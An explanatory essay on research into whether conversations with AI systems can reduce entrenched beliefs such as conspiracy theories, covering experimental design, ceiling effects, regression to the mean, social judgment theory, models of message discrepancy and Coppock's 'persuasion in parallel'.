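# Can AI dialogue change entrenched views without backfire or manipulation?

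## The question and how attitude change is measured

Researchers who study AI persuasion test whether text from an AI system can change what people believe, favour or do. Firmly held views are the hard cases. Belief in conspiracy theories is the standard example, because psychologists have long treated it as nearly immune to evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they found credible and give their evidence for it. An AI system then answered that evidence over three rounds of typed conversation, which took a little over eight minutes on average.

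Nieman Lab, in *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), printed one of these conversations. The participant believed that aliens had recently turned up at a shopping mall in Miami. As evidence, the participant said that every police officer in the city seemed to have come, that the news put this down to a fight among teenagers, and that a video showed something that looked like an alien. The AI summarized this in one sentence, which the participant rated 78 on a scale from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). Other participants started at 100. The AI replied that police often send many officers to a crowded place in case things get worse, and that the figure in the video could have been a costume, a shadow or a digital trick. The participant then asked why nobody had been arrested and why the place was so lit up. The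 AI answered these questions too, and after the last round the participant rated the sentence again.

If the second rating is lower, researchers still have to show that the view changed because of what the AI wrote, since people often give slightly different answers to the same question. The second rating could also be higher. A person who has just defended a theory against a machine might come away surer of it, and if that happens often, arguing with believers does harm. The ratings also don't measure whether the AI argued fairly. In the Miami conversation, the AI offered ordinary explanations that might be true, but cited no report of what had happened at the mall. In an exchange that the Los Angeles Times described in *Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of their…* (2024), a participant doubted that burning jet fuel could have brought down the twin towers, since it does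 not melt steel. The AI answered that the fuel burns at up to 1,832 degrees Fahrenheit, and that steel loses its strength at that heat without melting. Both replies might lower a rating by the same amount, but a reader could still judge one fairer than the other.

### Beliefs, attitudes and the distance between positions

A *belief* is what a person takes to be true, for example that an election was stolen. An *attitude* is how far a person favours or opposes something, such as a policy or a candidate. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, lists belief change and attitude change as separate outcomes. The distinction matters because someone can stop believing that a candidate cheated and still dislike the candidate as much as before.

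An *entrenched view* is a belief or attitude that a person is very sure of, considers important and keeps over time. A view can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a man may be certain that the moon landing was staged but rarely think about it. Costello and colleagues therefore asked participants both how sure they were of a conspiracy theory and how important it was to their understanding of the world. Stability is harder to measure because researchers can't tell from a single session how long someone has held a view.

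*Message discrepancy* is the distance between a person's own position and the position a message argues for. The Miami participant stood at 78 and the AI argued that the theory was false, a position of 0, so the discrepancy was 78 points. When the AI always argues for 0, the discrepancy is the same number as the person's confidence in the theory, so a difference in how people at 60 and people at 100 respond could come from either. Researchers can separate the two only by varying the position the AI argues for.

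A *correction* is an attempt to replace a false belief with a true one by giving evidence, and a *debunking dialogue* is a conversation in which an AI system does this by answering the person's stated reasons. *Backfire*, which older work also calls "boomerang", is a change away from the message. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) accept two baselines for measuring it: the person's own belief before the correction, or the belief of people who received no correction. The second is safer, for reasons explained with the numbers below, so "backfire" here always means a change measured against people who did not get the message.

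### How researchers make an AI argue

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to hold a conversation. Researchers get one to argue for a position by giving it instructions in ordinary language, called a prompt, before the conversation starts.

In the conspiracy experiment, researchers prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo to "very effectively persuade" the participant that the theory lacked support, and to use simple language. The prompt also included the participant's theory, reasons and rating, so the first reply could address the evidence that this person found convincing. Prompts can also set a persona for the model, a tone, or a preference for statistics over stories, as in experiments that Noels and colleagues describe.

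The position assigned to the AI can be false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) chose conspiracy theories their participants were uncertain about, and instructed the model to argue against the theory with some people and in favour of it with others. Because everyone's belief started near the middle, it had about as much room to rise as to fall.

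### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually assign people at random to either a conversation that argues against their view or a control group that follows the same procedure without the argument. Both groups rate their views before and after the conversation. In the 2024 experiment, a computer randomly assigned about 60 percent of participants to the debunking dialogue. The rest talked with the same model about the American medical system, whether they preferred cats or dogs, or their experiences with firefighters. With random assignment, the groups differ in age, politics or stubbornness only by chance, and these differences tend to shrink as the groups grow.

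The control group chats about dogs instead of waiting eight minutes so that it has nearly the same experience as the treated group. Both groups spend time typing, encounter the novelty of a polite machine, and see their own theory summarized in a sentence that they rate twice. Any effect these things have on the ratings is common to both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers compare them.

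In an invented example, eight people believe a conspiracy theory. Four discuss it with the AI and four discuss pets.

| Person | Topic | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | the theory | 90 | 60 | −30 |
| B | the theory | 80 | 50 | −30 |
| C | the theory | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| D | the theory | 100 | 95 | −5 |
| **Average** | **the theory** | **85** | **70** | **−15** |
| E | pets | 95 | 90 | −5 |
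| F | pets | 75 | 80 | +5 |
| G | pets | 85 | 78 | −7 |
| H | pets | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| **Average** | **pets** | **85** | **82** | **−3** |

The treated group's average fell by 15 points, but the average of the group that talked about pets also fell, by 3 points, even though nobody challenged that group's views. The effect of the dialogue is the gap between the two averages afterwards, 70 against 82, or 12 *percentage points*. Newspapers often report percentages instead. A fall from 85 to 70 is 15 points, but about 18 percent of the starting average. In this example, both groups started at the same average. Real groups seldom do, so researchers adjust statistically for the starting ratings.

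A single case like person C cannot establish backfire. C became 5 points surer of the theory after the AI argued against it, which would look like backfire to somebody reading only C's transcript, but F moved up by the same amount after a chat about pets. To show backfire, researchers need a group that ends up, on average, further from the message than a comparable group that never received it. An average fall of 12 points, meanwhile, does not rule out that a few people in the treated group became surer because of the AI's arguments. With only eight people, chance alone could produce the whole 12-point gap. Published experiments use hundreds or thousands of people and report a range of plausible values, the 95 percent confidence interval, alongside the average.

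The control conversation does not account for demand characteristics, the tendency of participants to give the answers they think a researcher wants. Swire-Thompson and colleagues point out that in a study of corrections, this would push people to report less belief. Someone who has just spent eight minutes reading that a theory is wrong can guess which answer the researcher wants, while someone who has talked about firefighters has no such hint. The comparison could therefore overstate how well persuasion works and hide some backfire.

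Who is included in the experiment also matters. Costello and colleagues analysed only people who had described a genuine conspiracy theory and rated it at 50 or higher. *Science* later issued an expression of concern about the published article. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the manuscript and the analysis code applied the screening criteria differently, and that an error in merging files had put stray rows into the public dataset. The researchers report that their corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. Their corrected data record of September 2026, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, has 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190 in the article.

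### Ceiling effects

People who start at the top of a 0 to 100 scale cannot show an increase, which is called a *ceiling effect*. Person D began at 100, so if the conversation had made D even more convinced, D could only have ticked 100 again. This is the biggest problem when testing for backfire, because the people one would most expect to become more convinced are the ones whose scores cannot rise.

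The same problem at the bottom of the scale is called a floor effect. Few participants in the conspiracy experiment initially intended to join a protest in support of their theory, and Costello and colleagues note that this may have left little room for a decrease.

The ends of the scale also interfere with the study of message discrepancy. Somebody at 60 can fall by at most 60 points, while somebody at 100 can fall by 100. If an argument lowers every belief by one fifth, the first person goes from 60 to 48 and the second from 100 to 80. The second person, who started further from the AI's position, moved more in points (20 against 12) but the same amount in percent. From the same data, an analyst who counts points will conclude that a larger gap helps persuasion, and an analyst who counts percentages will conclude that it makes no difference.

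### Regression to the mean

Ratings are noisy. A person who would usually answer about 90 may answer 100 one day and 82 another. So the people who give extreme answers the first time include a disproportionate number whose answers were made more extreme by noise. When they answer again, noise is as likely to make their answers less extreme as more extreme, so their average moves back toward the middle of the group. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, and it happens even when nobody has tried to persuade anyone.

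Its size depends on how reliable the question is. Researchers measure reliability by asking the same people twice with nothing in between and calculating the correlation, *r*, between the two sets of answers, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their place exactly. If the spread of the ratings stays the same, then on average

expected second rating = group average + *r* × (first rating − group average).

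If a group of believers averages 80 and the question has a reliability of 0.40, which is poor, people who first answered 100 will average 88 the second time, and people who first answered 55 will average 70. With a reliability of 0.85, the figures are 97 and about 59. The poor question produces a 12-point "success" among the most certain and a 15-point "backfire" among the least certain, even if no one's view has changed. It also makes people who start further from the AI's position appear to move more toward it.

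Swire-Thompson and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data for 30 people, using the same two reliabilities. They lowered each person's second rating by 2.5 points, as if a correction had worked equally well on everyone. Even so, with the unreliable question, simulated people who started with little belief were more likely to end up above their first rating, in what the researchers call the backfire zone.

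The remedy is again a control group, with researchers comparing people who started at the same score, such as 55, and either heard the argument or did not. The experiments in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues, 2022) used 21 false claims. One group read corrections, while another rated the same claims twice, three weeks apart, without learning anything about them in between. The second group's ratings were used to measure how reliable the ratings of each claim were and how often ratings rise on their own. Averaging the answers to several questions about one belief also helps, because the noise in them partly cancels out. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* combines several questions per measure, ratings before and after, and a group that saw no correction.

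### What might decide how far a person moves

Even when attitude change is measured well, researchers disagree about what to expect. Some think the distance between a message and the person's own position determines the outcome. They expect the message to work if it argues for something the person could accept (the latitude of acceptance) or has no firm opinion about (the latitude of noncommitment), and to fail or backfire if it argues for something the person finds objectionable (the latitude of rejection). Others expect good evidence to move people wherever they start, and blame earlier failures on evidence that was weak or did not address the person's actual reasons. A third group emphasizes *ego-involvement*, meaning how closely an issue is tied to a person's sense of who they are, and expects people to keep important convictions even when they hear a good argument against them. A separate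 question is when an AI that changes people's minds is manipulating them. *Manipulation* is influence that wrongs a person by the way it works on them, but what makes it wrong is disputed.

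## The view that distance from a person's own position decides

Social judgment theory is the best-known version of the view that distance decides. The psychologist Muzafer Sherif developed it in the 1950s with Carolyn Sherif and with Carl Hovland, who ran a research program on persuasion at Yale. They were trying to explain why people moved toward the message in some experiments, stayed where they were in others, and moved away in others. Muzafer Sherif argued in a 1958 address, *Some Needed Concepts in the Study of Social Attitudes*, that researchers could clear up much of the confusion over these results by no longer recording an attitude as a single score.

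### The anchor and the three latitudes

The theory takes its central idea from experiments on physical judgment. Someone who lifts a series of weights judges each one as heavy or light by comparison with a standard weight. Sherif thought that people judge opinions similarly, with their own position as the standard, or *anchor*. But people care about their own position, as they don't about a standard weight. Sherif remarked that a Baptist says "I am a Baptist" rather than reporting having formed a positive opinion of a particular church.

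To measure the latitudes, researchers write a set of statements that run from one extreme to the other. For the 1956 presidential election, Sherif and his collaborators used nine, ranging from A, that a Republican victory was absolutely essential for the country, through E, that the choice was hard to decide, to I, that a Democratic victory was absolutely essential. Participants received four sheets, each with the full list. They marked the statement they found most acceptable on the first sheet, any others they could accept on the second, the most objectionable on the third, and any other objectionable ones on the fourth. The statements marked on the first two sheets make up the latitude of acceptance, those marked on the last two make up the latitude of rejection, and the unmarked ones make up the latitude of noncommitment.

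Suppose two people both choose C, a moderately Republican statement. One also accepts everything from A to E and objects only to I. The other accepts B and C and objects to everything from E onward. They get the same score if only their preferred statement is counted. Social judgment theory predicts that a speech arguing for E will win over the first and annoy the second. Roger Nebergall, who developed the theory with the Sherifs, gave a similar example in an essay reprinted in Sereno and Mortensen's *Foundations of Communications Theory* (1970). In his example, some people in the exact middle of a scale don't care about the issue and object to very little, while others care a great deal and object to both sides. Nebergall expected the indifferent people to be much easier to persuade.

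The 1956 study had 406 participants from three universities in the Southwest, including Young Republicans and Young Democrats who were campaigning at the time. Participants with positions toward either extreme objected to more statements than moderates did, and the great majority of them objected to more statements than they accepted.

Sherif explained this by ego-involvement. When an issue is part of who people are, they become selective about what they accept and quick to reject the rest. In an earlier experiment, 300 students, about a third of them Black, sorted 114 statements about the social position of Black Americans by how favourable they were. When students could choose the number of piles, those with strong views tended to use only three or four. They also put a disproportionate number of statements, including many that were fairly neutral, in the pile furthest from their own position.

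The theory holds that people *assimilate* a message close to their own position, taking it to be closer than it is, and *contrast* a distant one, taking it to be further away than it is. In *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, Sherif, Taub and Hovland give an everyday example of being drawn toward a reference point. A man who thinks peaceful atomic power is 5 years away hears that experts expect it to take at least 10, and raises his estimate to 6 or 7. They write that under other conditions, people reject the new proposal and become more entrenched.

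Sherif was cautious about this last step. He wrote that someone who hears a distant message is irritated and "may even become more uncompromising", and that he suspected a connection with the boomerang effects that others had reported. *Social Judgment Theory*, from the textbook A First Look at Communication Theory, states more firmly that people who judge a message to be inside their latitude of rejection will adjust their attitude away from it.

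### Prohibition in Oklahoma and hours of sleep

Sherif's group studied views on prohibition in Oklahoma, where people cared about the issue. As Jackman and Sherif explain in *Group processes and communication on the Prohibition Issue*, it was the only state that still completely banned the production and sale of spirits, and five attempts at repeal had failed since 1907. In the experiment that Hovland, O. J. Harvey and Sherif published in 1957, the "drys" were 183 people from temperance groups, the Salvation Army and strict religious colleges. Committed "wets" were harder to find, and only 25 took part. The researchers compared both groups with college students they had not selected for their views. They measured everyone's latitudes with nine statements and, in a later session, played them a recorded talk that was strongly wet, strongly dry or moderately wet.

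Listeners misjudged the moderately wet talk in the expected ways. People with positions close to it thought it was closer to their own than it was, while drys heard it as wetter and wets heard it as drier. Of the 69 drys who heard the strongly wet talk, about 28 percent moved toward it and 23 percent moved away. Of 92 comparison students who heard the same talk, about 52 percent moved toward it and 24 percent moved away.

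The drys were much harder to persuade, which fits the theory, but the share of people who moved away from the talk's position was practically the same in both groups. If distance had repelled the drys, a larger share of them should have moved away. The experiment also can't show that distance made the drys resist. They were further from the talk's position than the students, but they also belonged to organizations that campaigned on the issue and had probably heard the arguments before.

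Stephen Bochner and Chester Insko avoided this problem in 1966 by varying the message instead of the audience. Most of the students in their study initially thought people need about eight hours of sleep a night. Each read an essay recommending either eight hours, seven, six, and so on down to zero. The essay named as its author either Sir John Eccles, a Nobel Prize-winning physiologist, or the director of a YMCA in Fort Worth. Opinions changed most at a recommendation of three hours for the YMCA director and one hour for Eccles. Recommendations of even less sleep were less effective, but they did not backfire.

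These peaks correspond to discrepancies of about five and seven hours, so an argument can depart far from the listener's view before it starts losing force. *A First Look at Communication Theory* takes the result to mean that a credible speaker can shrink the listener's latitude of rejection. In *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963) derived the same prediction from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that clash. Someone who disagrees with an author can relieve the discomfort by changing their mind or by dismissing the author as a fool. A YMCA director who says three hours of sleep is enough is much easier to dismiss than a Nobel laureate who says the same. The sleep experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also concerned a belief that few people build their identity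 around, so it provides little evidence about entrenched views.

### Three rules for how change depends on distance

"Too far" can mean several things, which are clearer as equations. Let *d* be the message discrepancy in points on a 0 to 100 scale, and let *C* be the change toward the message, so that a negative *C* is a move away from it.

The linear rule is

*C* = *kd*.

People move a fixed fraction *k* of the distance between their view and the message, however large that distance is. This rule follows from the assumption that people average their existing view with the message. *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change* (Huang, 2020) gives *k* as the weight of the message divided by the combined weight of the message and the existing view. If the existing view weighs nine times as much as the message, *k* is 0.1. An entrenched view is then one with a lot of weight, so it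 moves slowly, but a more distant message still moves it more.

The discounted rule is

*C* = *wd* · exp(−*gd*).

Here the message starts with a weight of *w* and loses weight as the distance *d* grows, at a rate set by *g*. Each extra point of distance gives the person further to move but also makes them take the message less seriously. The slope of the curve of change against distance is *w* · exp(−*gd*) · (1 − *gd*), which is zero when *d* = 1/*g*. Change grows up to that distance and shrinks after it.

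With *w* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.04, the peak is at 1/0.04 = 25 points, where the change is 0.5 × 25 × exp(−1), or about 4.6 points. At a distance of 80 points, the change is 0.5 × 80 × exp(−3.2), or about 1.6 points. In the sleep experiment, a peak at five hours for the YMCA director would mean a *g* of 0.2 per hour, and a peak at seven hours for Eccles would mean about 0.14. Huang describes an earlier version of the rule, by Michel Laroche, in which the discount also depends on the credibility of the source. When the discount is small enough, the peak lies beyond the end of the scale and change grows more and more slowly with distance, which an experimenter could easily mistake for the linear rule.

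The threshold rule comes closest to the textbook version of Sherif. Sahasrabuddhe, Neuhäuser and Lambiotte (2020), in *Modelling Non-Linear Consensus Dynamics on Hypergraphs*, use a form of it to simulate how opinions spread through groups. Each simulated person has two cutoffs. Opinions closer than the lower cutoff attract, opinions beyond the upper cutoff repel, and those in between do nothing. A simple version is

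*C* = *kd* inside the lower cutoff, 0 between the cutoffs, and −*kd* beyond the upper one.

The table compares the rules for an imaginary person, with *k* = 0.1 and cutoffs at 30 and 60 points.

| Message discrepancy | Linear rule | Discounted rule | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | +1.0 | +3.4 | +1.0 |
| 25 points | +2.5 | +4.6 | +2.5 |
| 50 points | +5.0 | +3.4 | 0 |
| 80 points | +8.0 | +1.6 | −8.0 |

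Only the threshold rule predicts backfire. Under the discounted rule, change can become arbitrarily small but never negative, because *w*, *d* and the exponential are all positive. People often confuse a smaller change with backfire. If a message 80 points away changes views less than a message 25 points away, as Bochner and Insko found, that is evidence against the linear rule but not evidence of backfire.

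Formal versions of social judgment theory do not need a boomerang effect. Cohen's (1971) *Models of Attitude Change in the Passive Communication Paradigm* presents several models, some with the effect and some without. In the model that Allahverdyan and Galstyan (2014) propose in *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, people ignore opinions that have no overlap with their own, and a boomerang appears only when the bias toward their existing view is extreme. Someone could therefore accept the latitudes and agree that distant messages persuade less, but still think that backfire is rare or never happens.

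### Problems with the latitudes and with ego-involvement

*Latitude of Acceptance and the Semantic Differential* raises the possibility that ceiling effects in the nine-statement questionnaire partly explain why committed people appear to have wide latitudes of rejection. Suppose everyone is equally tolerant, accepting any statement within two steps of their own, having no opinion on statements three steps away, and objecting to the rest. Someone at E, the middle statement, accepts five statements and objects to two. Someone at B, near one end, accepts four and objects to four. The person at B looks more closed-minded only because more of the statements are at least four steps away.

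Sherif tried to prevent ceiling effects by wording the end statements, A and I, so strongly that even campaign workers were reluctant to choose them. That keeps people off the ends, but it doesn't help with the person at B. The sorting experiment is better evidence because students who chose their own number of piles weren't rejecting positions from a fixed list.

A related problem affects the theory's best-known success at prediction. Nebergall reported that he and the Sherifs correctly predicted the direction of 246 out of 342 changes (72 percent) in people's positions shortly before the 1960 election. They based their predictions on whether a person accepted more statements on one side of their own position than on the other, and on which statement the person most objected to. Guessing at random would get about half right. But someone near the Republican end accepts more statements on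 the Democratic side simply because there are more statements there, and regression to the mean would also tend to move that person toward the middle. Nebergall acknowledged that a regression model could make predictions from a single score. It is hard to say how much the latitudes improved the predictions without knowing how well such a model would have done.

One problem with ego-involvement is that researchers often inferred it from group membership. They assumed that a Young Republican was involved in the election and that a member of a temperance group was involved in prohibition. This is plausible, but members of such groups also tend to know more about the issue, hold more extreme positions and have friends who agree with them. Any of these could make them harder to persuade. Defenders can reply that the number of piles a person uses in the sorting task measures involvement directly,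 and that the size of the latitude of noncommitment is a similar measure. But involvement was supposed to explain why some people tolerate fewer positions. If researchers call people involved because they reject many positions, involvement can't explain why they do so. *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, a work by supporters of the theory, reports studies on questions that earlier research had left open about how to specify differences in ego-involvement and what effects those differences have.

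Then there are the conflicting results. Some experiments found that change kept growing with distance, and others found that it peaked and fell. In *On the Relevance of Social Psychology*, Sherif replied that the results form a pattern once one specifies the conditions of each study. Cohen explains how this could work. In one of his versions of the theory,

*C* = *αd* · (*β*² − *d*²) / (*β*² + 1),

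where *α* is a constant and *β* is the distance at which attraction turns into repulsion. If people are uninvolved and *β* is very large, the fraction is close to 1 and the rule becomes linear. If people are involved and *β* is small, the curve rises, falls and goes below zero. So the same theory can produce a straight line for one topic and a boomerang for another.

That is a reasonable answer, but it makes the theory hard to refute unless researchers measure the latitudes first. For example, in Cohen's own experiment, students read sketches of members of an imaginary drama club, watched them introduce themselves on videotape, and then learned what each thought of the others. The students' attitudes moved by a constant fraction of the distance to each message, as the linear rule predicts. Cohen noted that social judgment theory could also explain this result if the students had low ego-involvement.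 That assumption is plausible here, since the club was imaginary and no one's identity depended on it. But if researchers can always assume low involvement after finding a linear result, no such result can count against the theory.

Huang's experiment raises a doubt about assimilation and contrast. It tested whether distance changes how much weight people give a message or where they think the message stands. The 448 participants, recruited online, read a message recommending a prison sentence. Huang varied both the length of the sentence and the upper limit of what readers would consider possible. In the best-fitting model, distance reduced the weight of the message but didn't change its perceived position, which suggests that a distant message can lose force even when people understand it well enough. The drys in Oklahoma did misplace the moderate talk, however, so strong commitment may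 still distort what people hear.

The upper limit also complicates the idea of distance. Huang builds on work by Edward Fink, Stan Kaplowitz and Connie Bauer, who proposed that a gap feels smaller to someone who has a wider range of possibilities in mind. In Huang's example, a person thinks of giving $20 to a charity and has a range of $10 to $50 in mind when somebody asks for $100. The $80 gap is twice the width of that range. If the person first hears that donations have run from $10 to $500, the same gap is only about a sixth of the range, and the model predicts that the request will work better. A fixed cutoff in points can't capture this effect, because neither the person's starting position nor the amount requested has changed.

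### Looking for repulsion

Repulsion is the prediction most relevant to backfire, and the evidence for it is weak. In 1971 Cohen already wrote that experiments on source credibility had usually found no boomerang, with exceptions when the source had very little credibility. He suggested that readers ignore a source they think is incompetent, but may suspect a trick from one they think is devious and move the opposite way. If that is right, distrust of the speaker causes the reversal, rather than distance alone.

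Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested distance and dislike separately in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. They thought earlier evidence for repulsion was weak. In several studies, participants saw opposing opinions from an out-group together with extreme opinions from their own group, so those who moved away from the out-group might have been following their own group. Some field studies had also failed to account for existing opinion trends.

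In their first experiment, 89 students in Groningen rated their opinions on 31 issues from 0 to 100. They then saw one other person's opinion on one issue, with no argument or information about who that person was, and rated the issue again. Each student did this several times with different issues and people, which gave 617 observations. The further the other person's opinion was from their own, the more the students moved toward it. The fitted curve implies a shift of about 2 points at a distance of 20 and about 17 points at a distance of 80. Adding terms that would let the curve bend back or turn negative did not significantly improve the fit. When students moved away, they had mostly started very close to the other person's opinion, with hardly any room to move closer.

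The second experiment tried to make participants dislike each other. In half of the design, students learned whether their partner had betrayed them in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by letting the other down, or had sent them an insulting message. They saw the partner's opinion and later exchanged persuasive messages. After seeing the opinion, 8.7 percent of them moved away from it, compared with 7.4 percent when the researchers did not try to create dislike, a difference well within what chance would produce. Without the manipulation, the relation between distance and opinion change was curved, but the average shift at large distances was still toward the partner.

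These results count against a general rule that distant opinions push people further away, but they have two weaknesses. First, no students re-rated the issues without seeing another person's opinion. Students far from a randomly chosen person are more often near the ends of the scale, so regression to the mean would usually move them toward that person. This could make the line too steep and hide some repulsion, though a 17-point shift between ratings less than an hour apart is a lot for regression to the mean to explain. Second, the manipulation produced little dislike. On a scale where 50 is neutral, students rated their partners 57 on average after it and 60 without it.

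A defender of Sherif could fairly add that the experiments left out what matters most in his theory. The researchers deliberately avoided group labels and covered many topics instead of one that the participants had organized their lives around. A First Look at Communication Theory says that tests of the theory need highly ego-involving issues, and a temperance campaigner might well react differently from a sociology student. But Takács and colleagues asked participants how important each issue was to them, and importance made no significant difference to how far they moved. When Sherif's group studied temperance campaigners, the campaigners kept their positions more often than the students did but were no more likely to move away. The discounted rule can explain most of this evidence if the discount is steep for some people and topics and nearly flat for others. Repulsion remains possible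 for people who are highly involved or who distrust the source, but the classic experiments did not establish it.

### What the theory predicts for an AI

A speaker in a hall has to give everybody the same message, which will be too timid for some listeners and too extreme for others. An AI talking with one person can find out where that person stands before it argues for anything. It could also ask which other positions the person would find reasonable or absurd, as the nine-statement questionnaire does. Social judgment theory recommends this approach. According to A First Look at Communication Theory, the best message is at the very edge of what the person accepts or has no firm opinion about.

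How much this would help depends on the rule. Suppose someone rates a conspiracy theory at 80, with the same invented numbers as in the table. Under the linear rule, the AI should argue for 0, that the theory is false, and can expect a drop of 8 points. Under the discounted rule, it should argue for 55, roughly that the evidence is unclear, and can expect a drop of 4.6 points, compared with 1.6 if it argued for 0. Under the threshold rule, it should go no lower than 50, where it can expect a drop of 3 points. Arguing for 0 would raise the person's rating to 88.

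In the debunking dialogues of Costello and colleagues, the AI always argued for a rating of 0, and participants started at 50 or higher. Under the threshold rule with these cutoffs, everyone who started above 60 should have become more convinced than similar people in the control group. Different cutoffs would change the numbers, but under the theory the worst results should still occur among people who are both very certain and highly involved.

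Unlike the other rules, this one also predicts that an AI that knows people's latitudes should persuade them better than an AI that knows only their positions, because two people at 80 can have different latitudes. If the sleep experiment carries over, people who regard the AI as an expert should also respond to more distant arguments than people who regard it as a biased machine. To test these predictions, researchers would have to vary the position the AI argues for while keeping the arguments equally good. That is difficult, because the evidence for "this theory is false" may be better than the evidence for "this theory is somewhat doubtful".

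## The view that evidence moves people wherever they start

Most of the temperance campaigners in Oklahoma kept their positions after hearing a talk against prohibition. Social judgment theory explains this by the distance between the talk and their existing views, but the talk's content may have been the reason instead. The campaigners had argued about alcohol for years, and a recording for a general audience probably contained little they couldn't answer.

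Researchers who favour this explanation think good evidence moves people toward the conclusion it supports, whatever they believed before. A believer and a doubter who read the same argument both move toward its conclusion by similar amounts, but still disagree afterwards because they started far apart. They think entrenched beliefs look immovable because the people who hold them seldom meet good evidence against their own reasons for believing.

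That last claim may sound odd, since most people who think NASA staged the moon landing have heard that it didn't. Costello and colleagues offer two explanations. Believers often know much more about their theory than the people who argue with them, so a sceptical friend soon runs out of answers. Believers in the same theory also have different reasons for it. An article on how steel weakens in a fire is irrelevant to someone whose doubts about September 11 concern the stock market. The Los Angeles Times described a reply that did address a participant's reason. The participant thought that someone had killed Princess Diana so that Prince Charles could remarry, and the AI pointed out that Charles didn't remarry until eight years after her death. Gordon Pennycook, one of the researchers, told the newspaper that it was validating "to know that evidence does matter".

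### Persuasion in parallel

The idea that opposed groups move together takes its name from *Persuasion in Parallel*, by the political scientist Alexander Coppock (2021). Coppock pictures each group as a line on a graph. The lines sit at different heights because the groups disagree, but they have the same slope because information moves both groups' views by the same amount.

Coppock distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis from a weak one. The strong form is that information has exactly the same effect on everyone. Coppock admits this is easy to refute, since a large enough experiment will find some difference between groups. The weak form is that information never moves one group toward the conclusion it supports and another group away. Coppock defends the weak form as the norm, allowing for rare exceptions, and adds that differences in the size of the effect seldom matter politically.

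In one experiment, Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby tested a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator then running for president, argued for replacing the American tax code with a flat tax of 14.5 percent. They recruited 860 people from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 518 journalists, lawyers, political staffers and other policy professionals. A random half of the participants read the article, and a control group read nothing. Both groups then rated their support for a flat tax from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly favour).

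| Sample | Party | Effect of the article | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Republicans | +1.13 | 0.20 |
| Mechanical Turk | Democrats | +0.54 | 0.15 |
| Policy professionals | Republicans | +0.52 | 0.25 |
| Policy professionals | Democrats | +0.29 | 0.20 |

All four groups moved toward Paul's position, which supports the weak form of the view. The results fit the strong form less well. On Mechanical Turk, the article moved Republicans twice as far as Democrats, and the gap of 0.59 points is more than twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Democrats began further from Paul's position but moved less, contrary to the linear rule in the previous section. Among the professionals, the estimate for Democrats is small enough that the true effect could be zero. These results are "parallel" only in direction, since the groups moved different distances.

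Coppock's claim is also limited to facts and arguments, which Coppock calls persuasive information. It leaves out *group cues*, meaning news about who supports what. When people learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republicans usually like it more and Democrats like it less. Coppock concedes that many messages contain both kinds of content, as Paul's article did when it identified him as a Republican. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the kind of message most likely to split people by identity. If users see an AI as belonging to the other side, its arguments may work partly as a group cue.

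Andrew Guess and Coppock ran three further experiments, on the minimum wage, gun control and capital punishment. The capital punishment experiment reworked a famous 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, who gave supporters and opponents the same mixed evidence about whether it deters murder. Lord and his colleagues concluded that each side had become more extreme, but they relied on participants' own judgments of how much their attitudes had changed. They also had no control group, because everyone saw evidence on both sides. Guess and Coppock randomly varied the evidence and also measured attitudes directly. No group in any of their three experiments moved away from the evidence, and later attempts to produce backfire have mostly failed too.

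The 1979 study and its successors did find that people rate evidence against their position as worse than evidence for it. Coppock thinks this misled researchers. Someone can call an argument weak, resent having to read it, and still move slightly toward its conclusion.

The shifts are small, typically about five percentage points after an article or a video, and a third to a half of that remains after ten days. Coppock (2016), in *Positive, Small, Homogeneous, and Durable*, reports that views changed in the same direction across 20 survey experiments, whatever people's initial beliefs or ideology. Someone watching a single argument at a family dinner couldn't notice a shift that small, and might reasonably conclude that the relative can't be persuaded.

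### A believer and a doubter see the same recount

Coppock's 2016 work builds on Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under this rule, two people can learn the same thing from the same evidence and still disagree. Suppose a believer is 90 percent sure that a county's voting machines switched votes, and a doubter puts the chance at 20 percent. Officials then count the paper ballots by hand, and the results match the machines' totals.

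Both people think a match would have an 80 percent chance of happening if the machines were honest and a 20 percent chance if they had switched votes, perhaps because a cheat might also have tampered with the paper. The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that the theory is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of a match if the theory is true ÷ chance of a match if it is false).

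The fraction on the right, the *likelihood ratio*, is 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or one quarter. The believer's odds fall from 9 to 2.25, a probability of 69 percent. The doubter's odds fall from 0.25 to 0.0625, a probability of about 6 percent. The table also includes two more people who read the recount the same way.

| Belief before | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
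| 99% | 99 | 24.75 | 96% | −3 |
| 90% | 9 | 2.25 | 69% | −21 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 20% | −30 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 6% | −14 |

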